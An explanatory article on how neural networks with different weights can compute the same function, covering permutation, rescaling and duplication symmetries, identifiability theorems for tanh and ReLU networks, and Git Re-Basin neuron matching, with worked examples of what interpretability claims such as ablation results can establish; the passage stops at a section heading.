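# What interpretability can claim when different weights compute the same function

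## Different weights, the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the final values by hand, and looking at them does not reveal how the network arrives at its answers.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as identifying the mechanisms inside a trained network that produce its behaviour. These mechanisms include features (properties of the input that some part of the network responds to), circuits (sets of parts that together produce a behaviour) and learned algorithms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually break the network into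 parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test the hypothesis.

Interpretability research starts from one particular set of weights, but many other sets give exactly the same output for every possible input. A researcher who measures something inside a network therefore needs to know whether the measurement would be the same for another set of weights that computes the same function.

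### A network with two hidden neurons

In a feedforward network, numbers enter at one end, pass through one or more hidden layers of neurons and leave as the output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer multiplies by the neuron's outgoing weights. A layer's representation is the pattern of activations it produces in response to inputs.

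A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The first neuron has incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 2. The second has incoming weight −1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3. At x = 3 their activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2 × 2 = 4. At x = −2 their activations are 0 and 2, so the output is 3 × 2 = 6. Between x = 0 and x = 1 both activations are 0, so the output is 0. The graph falls with slope −3 until x = 0, stays flat until x = 1, and then rises with slope 2.

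One interpretation of this network is that the first neuron handles inputs above 1 and the second handles negative inputs. Researchers test such interpretations by ablation, in which they set a component's activation to zero, or delete it in some other way, and see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues class ablation as a causal intervention. Removing the first neuron changes the output at x = 3 from 4 to 0 and leaves the output at x = −2 unchanged, as the interpretation predicts.

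### Reordering, rescaling and duplicating neurons

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Writing the second neuron first gives 3·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is the same sum. For a layer of any size, matrices state the rule compactly. Let the network be f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b), where σ is the activation function, each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, b holds the biases and each column of W₂ holds one neuron's outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by P reorders its entries. The rule, as Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it for a layer in a deeper network, is to replace

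W₁ with PW₁, b with Pb, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ.

This works for two reasons. The activation function treats every entry separately and in the same way, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). And the transpose Pᵀ undoes P, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Hence

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b) = W₂σ(W₁x + b).

In the example, the swap changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), the biases from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) and the outgoing weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2). Ainsworth and colleagues credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who described it in 1990. They add that the equivalent ordering a training run ends on depends only on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data.

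ReLU networks allow a second change that preserves the function. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. In the example, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 turns its term into 0.5·ReLU(4x − 4). At x = 3, its activation rises from 2 to 8, but the output is still 4. The factor must be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that some methods for storing a network at lower numerical precision first use this kind of rescaling to even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers.

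The third change adds a neuron. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, state the rule: copy a neuron's incoming weights (and its bias with them), then divide its outgoing weights between the copies so that they add up to the original. Applied to the first neuron of the original network, an even split gives

f(x) = 1·ReLU(x − 1) + 1·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x).

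In matrix form, W₁ becomes MW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂M⁺, where M has the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and M⁺ has the rows (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). M⁺ only has to satisfy M⁺M = I, so the split need not be even. Replacing the two halves with 0.9 and 0.1 gives outgoing weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Outgoing weights of 5 and −3 would also work, since they too add up to 2.

At x = 3 the four versions compare as follows. The last two columns concern a neuron that switches on above x = 1.

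| Version | Formula | Output | Activation of the neuron | Output after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Swapped | 3·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 0.5·ReLU(4x − 4) + 3·ReLU(−x) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Duplicated | ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x) | 4 | 2 in each copy | 2 |

### Orbits, invariants and identifiability

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all x, where θ stands for the weights and g for the change. A change that preserves the output only on the training data does not meet the condition. The three changes above are the permutation, scaling and duplication symmetries.

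A network's orbit is the set of all weight settings reachable from it through a given collection of symmetries. With reordering and rescaling alone, the example's orbit consists of every network of the form (2/c)·ReLU(cx − c) + (3/d)·ReLU(−dx), where c and d are positive and the two neurons can be in either order. Duplication adds networks with three or more neurons to the orbit. Mathematicians usually describe symmetries as a group, in which any two operations can be combined, but an operation that turns two neurons into three cannot follow one that has produced five. Sareen and colleagues therefore use a groupoid, a looser structure in which only matching operations combine.

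A measurement is invariant if it gives the same result everywhere in the orbit, and coordinate-dependent if the result can change. Which it is depends on the chosen symmetries. For example, the network's output after removing a neuron is invariant under reordering and rescaling, as long as the researcher tracks the neuron to its new position. It becomes coordinate-dependent if the symmetries also include duplicating neurons.

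Something is identifiable when the available evidence fixes it uniquely, but often the evidence fixes it only up to a set of symmetries. Zhao and colleagues call weights identifiable up to a set of symmetries if those symmetries connect every two weight settings that compute the same function. Whether the known symmetries do this depends on the architecture and must be proved. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to interpretability. They put hypotheses in the same class if a researcher's interactions with a model cannot tell them apart, and call a quantity identifiable up to such a class if it is constant within the class and differs between classes. One can identify the point x = 1 where the graph bends upwards from f alone, but not the number of hidden neurons or the first neuron's incoming weight, which might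 be 1 or 4.

Interpretability researchers can inspect a network's weights directly, so they do not have to infer them from the function. In the rescaled network, they can measure that the first neuron's activation at x = 3 is 8. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' statement that identifiability concerns what one can recover, not which entities exist. But the function does not support the conclusion that this neuron matters more than one with an activation of 2, or that another network that does the same job will also contain an activation of 8.

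### Claims about functions, components and raw numbers

Some statements about a network are claims about its function, such as "the output at x = 3 is 4" or "the output is zero between 0 and 1". By definition, these hold for every network in the orbit, including those produced by duplication.

Other claims are about a component, such as "the neuron that switches on above x = 1 produces the rising part of the graph." A swap moves this neuron from first to second place in the layer, but the claim remains true as long as "the neuron" is identified by its behaviour rather than its position. The claim also remains true after rescaling, because ReLU(4x − 4) switches on at the same point as ReLU(x − 1).

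Claims about raw numbers or positions are the most fragile. "Neuron 1 responds to large inputs" becomes false when the neurons are swapped. "The second neuron has the larger outgoing weight" is true of the original network, where the outgoing weights are 2 and 3, but rescaling the first neuron by ¼ raises its outgoing weight to 8. The first neuron then has the larger weight, although the network still computes the same function.

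Combining such numbers can produce a quantity that stays the same across these networks. Incoming weight times outgoing weight is 1 × 2 = 2 for the first neuron of the original and 4 × 0.5 = 2 after rescaling. In the duplicated network, the two copies contribute 1 each, which again totals 2. This number is the amount by which the slope of the graph increases at x = 1, so it is a property of the function. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, generalize this to networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU, they take all the neurons that switch at the same boundary, multiply each one's outgoing weights by the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias, and add up the results. They prove that two networks lie in the same orbit under a catalogue of symmetries, which includes the three above,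 exactly when these totals and a leftover linear part agree.

### What removing a neuron can establish

Much of interpretability rests on ablation results, which are component claims. They survive rescaling because ablation sets the activation to zero, and four times zero is still zero. Fixing the activation at some other number gives results that rescaling can change. For example, holding the first neuron at 1 when x = 3 gives an output of 2 in the original network and 0.5 in the rescaled one. Kim tested removal in much larger models by rescaling attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In every audit, the decisions based on removing heads were identical before and after rescaling.

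Duplicating a neuron, by contrast, changes the effect of removing it. Removing the original neuron lowers the output at x = 3 from 4 to 0, while removing one of two equal copies lowers it only to 2. With ten equal copies, the output would fall to 3.6, and each copy would look nearly dispensable. With the split into 5 and −3, removing one copy gives −6 and removing the other gives 10. Each result is correct for the network in which it is measured, but none can be read as the importance of "the neuron for inputs above 1" to the function, because the function does not determine how many such neurons there are or how much each contributes. Removing all the copies together gives 0 again, so a claim about the importance of the whole set still holds. In a large network, though, a researcher has to find that set first.

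Trained language models do contain redundancy of roughly this kind. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a set of six neurons involved in predictions after the word "an", with most other neurons in the same layers switched off. The paper compares predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Removing any one of the six leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so the prediction barely changes. Removing a particular pair raises it to 0.65, and also removing a third neuron raises it to 2.20. The neurons contribute unequally and are only partly interchangeable, so they are not exact copies and no symmetry of the network exchanges them. Still, an experimenter who removed them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered much. Not all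 sets are this redundant. In one that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Joshi and colleagues set the same limit on claims about circuits. An ablation shows that the intervention changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not yet that the behaviour has a unique location.

### Equivalent networks and networks that differ

Networks from separate training runs usually don't compute exactly the same function, unlike the pairs discussed so far. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The networks started from different random weights and reached six distinct solutions. These fall into two families, which both solve the task but compute different functions.

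For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) both give the right answer on all four XOR inputs. At (½, ½), which is not part of the task, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so no reordering, rescaling or duplication can turn one into the other.

A finding about one network can fail to hold in another for two reasons, which call for different responses. The finding may depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights a network has, or the separately trained networks may really differ. Kim's procedure isolates the first cause by rewriting one trained network with a known symmetry, checking numerically that the outputs have not changed, and only then comparing the measurement before and after. Because the network is not retrained, any difference beyond rounding error can come only from the choice of weights. A comparison between two training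 runs mixes both causes. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's may remove the mismatch, or the mismatch may remain because the two networks have learned to do different things.

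## How far a function fixes the network that computes it

Reordering, rescaling and duplicating neurons leave a network's function unchanged, but there may be other symmetries. If there are, two networks can compute the same function and still differ in ways that none of these changes can undo, and a claim about a neuron in one may be false of the other. For particular classes of networks, identifiability theorems establish a complete list of the symmetries.

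### Tanh networks

An early theorem of this kind covers networks whose activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight does not change the output. For example, 2·tanh(x − 1) equals −2·tanh(1 − x). Zhao and colleagues list these sign flips alongside the reordering of neurons that Hecht-Nielsen described in 1990. A hidden layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways and its signs chosen in 2ⁿ ways, so ten neurons give about 3.7 billion versions of the same network.

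Hecht-Nielsen's observation does not rule out further symmetries. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann ruled them out for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*. Such a network has the form

f(x) = c₀ + c₁·tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ·tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias and cᵢ its outgoing weight. The network is irreducible if it meets three conditions:

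- no outgoing weight cᵢ is zero;
- no neuron has only zeros as incoming weights, which would make its activation a constant;
- no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, either exactly or after a sign flip.

If a network breaks one of these conditions, a smaller network can compute the same function, because one can delete the useless neuron, add the constant to c₀ or merge the matching pair. Sussmann proved that if two irreducible networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden neurons and differ only by the order of those neurons and by sign flips.

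The proof relies on the fact that a weighted sum of tanh activations can be constant only when every weight is zero, provided no neuron is constant and no two match up to sign. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one formula from the other gives a constant sum of tanh terms. A neuron with no counterpart in the other network would keep its nonzero weight in this sum, which is impossible, so every neuron has a counterpart. The outgoing weights must also agree, or their difference would remain in the sum.

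Complex numbers help show why the fact holds. Along a suitably chosen straight line through the input space, each neuron becomes tanh(at + b), and a sign flip can ensure that a > 0. For complex t, this function goes to infinity at certain points, and the nearest ones to the real line are at −b/a ± iπ/(2a). These points are closer to the real line when a is larger, and they differ between neurons with the same a but different b. A neuron with the largest a therefore goes to infinity at a point where every other term in the sum is finite. The other terms can't cancel it there, so its weight must be zero. Repeating the argument removes the remaining neurons one at a time.

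Charles Fefferman studied deeper tanh networks in 1994. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), he showed that under certain conditions the function determines the architecture as well as the weights, up to the standard symmetries.

A theorem like Sussmann's lets a researcher infer some of a network's internal structure from its behaviour alone. Suppose swapping the two inputs of an irreducible tanh network never changes its output, so that f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁). Swapping the two incoming weights of every neuron then produces a second network that computes the same function. By Sussmann's theorem, the second network must have the same neurons as the original, up to order and sign, so every neuron either weights the two inputs equally or has a partner with the weights swapped. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*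 (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for deep networks. Its example is an image segmentation model whose output rotates along with the image. If the model's weights are identifiable, rotating the image must act on each hidden layer through that layer's own symmetries, for instance by permuting its neurons.

### Where a ReLU network bends

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and the corner between them plays the role that the infinities play for tanh. A neuron v·ReLU(w·x + b) bends where w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a point with one input, a line with two, and a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent with more. Its position determines w and b up to a common factor, and the change of slope across it equals the outgoing weight times the length of w. The example network, 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x), bends at x = 1 and x = 0.

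However, a bend does not determine on which side the neuron is active. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so 2·ReLU(x − 1) and its mirror image 2·ReLU(1 − x) differ only by the straight line 2(x − 1), which has no bend. Replacing a neuron with its mirror image therefore adds a linear term to the function, and the network computes the same function only if something else cancels that term.

In the example nothing does. Mirroring the neuron that bends at 1 changes the slope everywhere by −2, mirroring the one that bends at 0 changes it by +3, and mirroring both changes it by +1. But if the outgoing weight 3 were 2, the slope changes would be −2 and +2. Mirroring both neurons would then only shift the function by a constant, which a bias on the output can absorb:

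2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(−x) = 2·ReLU(1 − x) + 2·ReLU(x) − 2.

At x = 3 both sides equal 4. The neuron that bends at 1 produces all of this output on the left, so removing it gives 0, but on the right the neuron that bends at 1 is off, so removing it changes nothing. Ablation at x = 3 would therefore make the neuron look essential in one network and irrelevant in the other. Neither network contains duplicate neurons, and reordering and rescaling the neurons cannot turn one network into the other.

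Such cases are exceptional. *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) characterizes the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), the result is that generic weights have only the permutation and scaling symmetries. Almost all weights are generic. The exceptions are degenerate cases in which several neurons combine into a single linear function.

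*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies the exceptions algebraically. Some are like the cases Sussmann excluded: a neuron with a zero outgoing weight, a neuron with zero incoming weights, and two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of each other. All the remaining symmetries belong to one class, which comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

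For a network with one output, Ramakrishnan also gives a test that, if passed, guarantees the weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling. No outgoing weight vᵢ may be zero, no two neurons may share a boundary, and the sum β₁v₁w₁ + … + βₙvₙwₙ must not be zero for any choice of βᵢ from −1, 0 and 1, apart from all zeros. The original example passes because its products are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × (−1) = −3, and no such combination of 2 and −3 gives zero. The altered example fails because its products, 2 and −2, add up to zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution pass with probability 1, because failing requires an exact equation to hold. Trained weights are not drawn this way, and a penalty on large weights, for example, can push a neuron's outgoing weights towards zero.

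### Deeper networks and hidden symmetries

In a network with two hidden layers, a second-layer neuron receives

z(x) = u₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₙ·ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ) + d

and switches on where z(x) = 0. This boundary is itself bent. Wherever it crosses the boundary of first-layer neuron j, the slope of z changes by uⱼwⱼ and the boundary turns. The angle of the turn therefore carries information about uⱼ, the weight that connects the two neurons. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, published in 2020, to recover a network's weights from the geometry of its function. In the version given by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, their theorem requires every boundary in one layer to cross every boundary in the next. It also requires the function to change visibly wherever a neuron switches on or off, at least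 near the crossings.

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, published the same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. They constructed weights for these networks that are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Grigsby and colleagues gave a similar result for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. Both results show that such weights exist, but not that every network with one of these architectures is identifiable.

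Many are not. Grigsby and colleagues use the term hidden symmetries for those that go beyond reordering and rescaling, and describe several ways in which they arise. One involves two neurons in neighbouring layers that are never active at the same time. Take first-layer neurons p = ReLU(x − 1) and q = ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron

s = ReLU(q + αp − 2),

where α is the weight from p to s. When x is above 1, q is 0, and s stays off for any α that is zero or negative. When x is 1 or less, p is 0 and α makes no difference. The network therefore computes the same function with α = −1, α = −100 or no connection at all. A researcher who found α = −100 might conclude that p strongly inhibits s. That would be a correct reading of the weights, but an equivalent network has no such inhibition.

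Hidden symmetries also arise when a later neuron never switches on, or when a later layer erases distinctions that earlier layers computed. They can also arise when the activations entering a layer all lie in a flat, lower-dimensional subspace, because some changes to that layer's weights then have no effect on its output.

Grigsby and colleagues investigated how common such symmetries are by drawing random weights for small networks and estimating each network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter its function. A hidden symmetry that allows continuous changes, as α does, reduces this number. The layers had as many neurons as the network had inputs (5, 10 or 15), and the team drew 5,000 sets of weights for each architecture.

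| Width | Full functional dimension, three hidden layers | Full functional dimension, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries became more common with depth and rarer when width and input dimension grew together. When the input dimension stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers grew, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly. The estimates can be too low but not too high, so the true shares may be larger. The networks were tiny and untrained, so the experiment does not show how often hidden symmetries occur after training.

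Functional dimension also misses symmetries that jump from one weight setting to another, such as mirroring. Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs and three neurons:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

equals

ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

for all x and y. At x = y = 0 both give −6, but none of the neurons is active in the first formula and all three are active in the second. The example meets the conditions of a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues had used to guarantee the absence of hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan concludes that these conditions can at best show local identifiability, meaning that no equivalent weights lie nearby except those that reordering and rescaling produce.

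Grillo and Montúfar have since proved more broadly that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has some weights that are unique up to reordering and rescaling, and that remain so after any sufficiently small change. But they also show that Sussmann's link between irreducibility and uniqueness fails in deep ReLU networks. They construct networks in which removing any neuron would change the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing it, in ways that rescaling does not explain. Pruning every superfluous neuron from a network therefore does not guarantee that the remaining weights are the only ones that compute the function, even up to reordering and rescaling.

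One reason why depth makes such a difference is that the second layer never receives a negative input. Gegenfurtner and colleagues point out that a neuron with non-negative incoming weights and bias then never switches off and behaves as a linear function. Suppose p and q are two activations from the layer below. Because neither is negative,

ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p + 2q) = 2p + 3q = ReLU(2p) + ReLU(3q).

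Both neurons in the left version respond to a mixture of p and q, while each neuron in the right version responds to only one of them. Whether a neuron represents one thing or several can therefore depend on which of two equivalent networks training produced.

For a class of networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the generic weights that compute a given function, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks are equivalent. They also show that the function fixes a first-layer boundary if at least one second-layer neuron is active somewhere on it, meaning that every other generic network with the same architecture and function has that boundary too. Finally, they construct networks that are not identifiable even though every two consecutive layers are, so checking layers in pairs cannot establish that a whole network is identifiable.

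Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, claim to characterize completely which ReLU networks of any depth compute the same function. They translate the networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values between 0 and 1. Two non-degenerate networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a finite number of steps, each applying one of the logic's axioms, turns one into the other. The two networks can have different architectures. The axioms give all the permitted steps, but a researcher with two particular networks still has to find a sequence of steps that connects them.

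### From weights to representations

Many interpretability methods work with a network's activations instead of its weights. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma asked in 2021 how far a model's output probabilities fix its final representation, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. They consider models that give output y, for input x, the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

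where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y a possible next token (a word or part of one). f(x) is the final representation of the text, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for token y.

These probabilities depend only on dot products. One can therefore multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by the transposed inverse of A without changing them. Roeder and colleagues proved that under certain conditions nothing else is possible. The argument starts from the log-ratio of two output probabilities, in which the sum over y′ cancels:

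log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. If f(x) has M dimensions, we can choose M pairs of outputs and stack the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix L, and the differences g′(y) − g′(y₀) for the same pairs as the rows of L′. Then L·f(x) = L′·f′(x). If L′ is invertible, f′(x) = L′⁻¹L·f(x), and the matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every input.

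The theorem requires both models to have this output form, with representations of the same dimension, and their probabilities to be exactly equal. It also requires the outputs to be diverse enough to provide M pairs for which L and L′ are both invertible. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer fails this diversity condition, because ten vectors have at most nine independent differences. Language models are more likely to meet it, because their vocabularies are usually much larger than the dimension of their representations.

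When the conditions hold, any property that a linear function can read from one model's final representation can also be read linearly from the other's. Individual coordinates, lengths and angles may differ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but stretching the second coordinate by a factor of ten moves them about 84 degrees apart. A claim that two concepts have nearly perpendicular directions can therefore be true of one model and false of another with identical outputs. The theorem applies to any network that computes f, including a transformer, but only to its final representation.

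### Models that almost agree

Separately trained models don't have exactly equal probabilities. In their 2025 paper *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Beatrix Nielsen, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from being linear transformations of each other.

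The counterexample relies on very confident models. In a version with four labels and two dimensions, one model places the output vectors of labels A, B, C and D at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It represents each input by ten times the vector of its correct label. The other model does the same but swaps the positions of B and C. Both give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005 for every input. The divergence falls to about 0.00000004 if the representations are twenty times the length of the label vectors instead of ten.

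No linear map takes one model's representations to the other's, however long the vectors are. In the original model, A and C point in opposite directions, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the other model they are perpendicular. The two models assign the lowest probability to different wrong labels. The log-ratios in Roeder and colleagues' proof depend on such differences, but they barely affect KL divergence, because it weights each log-ratio by the probability of the label, which here is tiny.

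Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined another distance between models, based on how much the differences between their log-probabilities vary across inputs. They proved that when this distance is small, the models' representations are close to linear transformations of each other. In experiments with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that models with good predictions can have dissimilar representations. In experiments with synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. Similar accuracy, or even a low KL divergence, is thus weak evidence that two models represent their inputs in the same way. Comparing their log-probabilities, including those of unlikely outputs, gives better evidence.

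### Exact theorems and trained networks

Weights are also hard to infer when different networks compute nearly equal functions. The functions 2·ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 0.999) + ReLU(x − 1.001) never differ by more than 0.001, but the first comes from one neuron and the second from two. A researcher who knew both functions exactly could tell them apart, because the first bends once and the second twice, but a researcher whose measurements have an error of 0.001 could not. Gegenfurtner and colleagues cite earlier work by Dennis Elbrächter and colleagues on inverse stability, the question of whether networks with nearly equal functions must have nearly equal weights, up to symmetry.

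A theorem that assumes two networks agree on all inputs does not apply when they are only known to agree on a finite dataset. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x) is zero between 0 and 1, so if all the available inputs lie in that range, a network with no neurons fits them perfectly. The two XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues also agree on every input in their task but compute different functions. Real data cover only a small part of the possible inputs to an image or language model, so agreement on a test set is much weaker than the agreement the theorems require.

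The theorems are more useful for interpreting a mismatch. If two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer do not match after the best reordering and sign flips, Sussmann's theorem implies that they compute different functions. In deep ReLU networks, the same mismatch could come from a hidden symmetry, and the researcher would have to compare the outputs to find out. If a network is identifiable, a claim about one of its neurons, such as where it switches on, holds for every network of the same architecture that computes the same function. The claim may not hold for a wider network, which can contain duplicate or otherwise redundant neurons.

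How much of this applies to other architectures depends on what has been proved for them. Shahverdi and colleagues list proofs for feedforward networks with tanh, sigmoid and certain polynomial activations. They describe the ReLU case as a well-known open problem with only partial results, although Zhang and Bölcskei claim to have solved it for non-degenerate networks. The listed results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, cover polynomial activations. Those for attention mainly concern simplified linear versions. Shahverdi and colleagues list no theorem for a complete transformer of the kind used in language models.

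## Git Re-Basin: aligning two networks by reordering their neurons

Even when two separately trained networks compute different functions, their weights may differ partly because their neurons are in a different order. Ainsworth and colleagues designed Git Re-Basin to remove the difference due to ordering. It reorders one network's neurons to match the other's, then tests the match by averaging the two networks' weights.

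### Loss barriers and the single-basin conjecture

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when they compute the same function, if their neurons are in different orders. For example, swapping the two neurons in the network 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x) gives a second network with the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of 0, a bias of −½ and an outgoing weight of 2½. Neither neuron ever switches on, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input, while both originals output 4 at x = 3.

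Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. If two networks have weights A and B, the points on the straight line between them are (1 − λ)A + λB, where λ runs from 0 to 1. Ainsworth and colleagues define the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of its two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

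If the loss is the squared error at x = 3, the original and swapped networks both have a loss of 0, while the midpoint has a loss of 16. The barrier is therefore 16, although the two networks compute the same function.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to get such pairs. In spawning, both networks continue training from the same partly trained network. The permutation method takes two independently trained networks and reorders the neurons of one.

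In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be reordered so that no barrier separates any two of them. SGD is the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. If the conjecture is true, ordinary training nearly always ends in the same basin (a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss), apart from the order of the neurons.

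The evidence in the 2021 paper was mostly indirect. Entezari and colleagues found no statistical difference between the barriers separating separately trained networks and those separating randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the same result could appear if trained networks fell into several groups that no reordering could connect. A direct test has to find an order that removes the barrier, and there are too many to try one by one. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders.

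### Matching neurons by their activations

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of two neurons, with these activations on three inputs:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For each possible pair, the method multiplies the two activations on every input and adds up the products:

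| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 5 |
| A2 | 6 | 0 |

Keeping B's neurons in their current order pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 2 + 0 = 2. Swapping them gives 5 + 6 = 11, so the method swaps them. The swap also reduces the sum of squared differences between paired activations from 20 to 2. The order with the largest total always has the smallest sum of squared differences, because the order affects that sum only through these products.

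For a layer of d neurons, this is a linear assignment problem, like assigning d workers to d jobs when the value of each pairing is known. There are d! possible assignments, but standard algorithms find the best one in polynomial time. The method solves each layer separately, then rearranges B's weights by replacing Wₗ with PₗWₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ, where Pₗ is the permutation matrix for layer l.

An assignment gives every neuron a partner, even if the other network has no real counterpart for it. The best assignment can also change when neurons are rescaled, because the products depend on the size of the activations. Correlation coefficients avoid this problem because they stay the same when a neuron's activations are multiplied by a positive number. Ainsworth and colleagues found that they worked equally well.

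### Matching neurons by their weights

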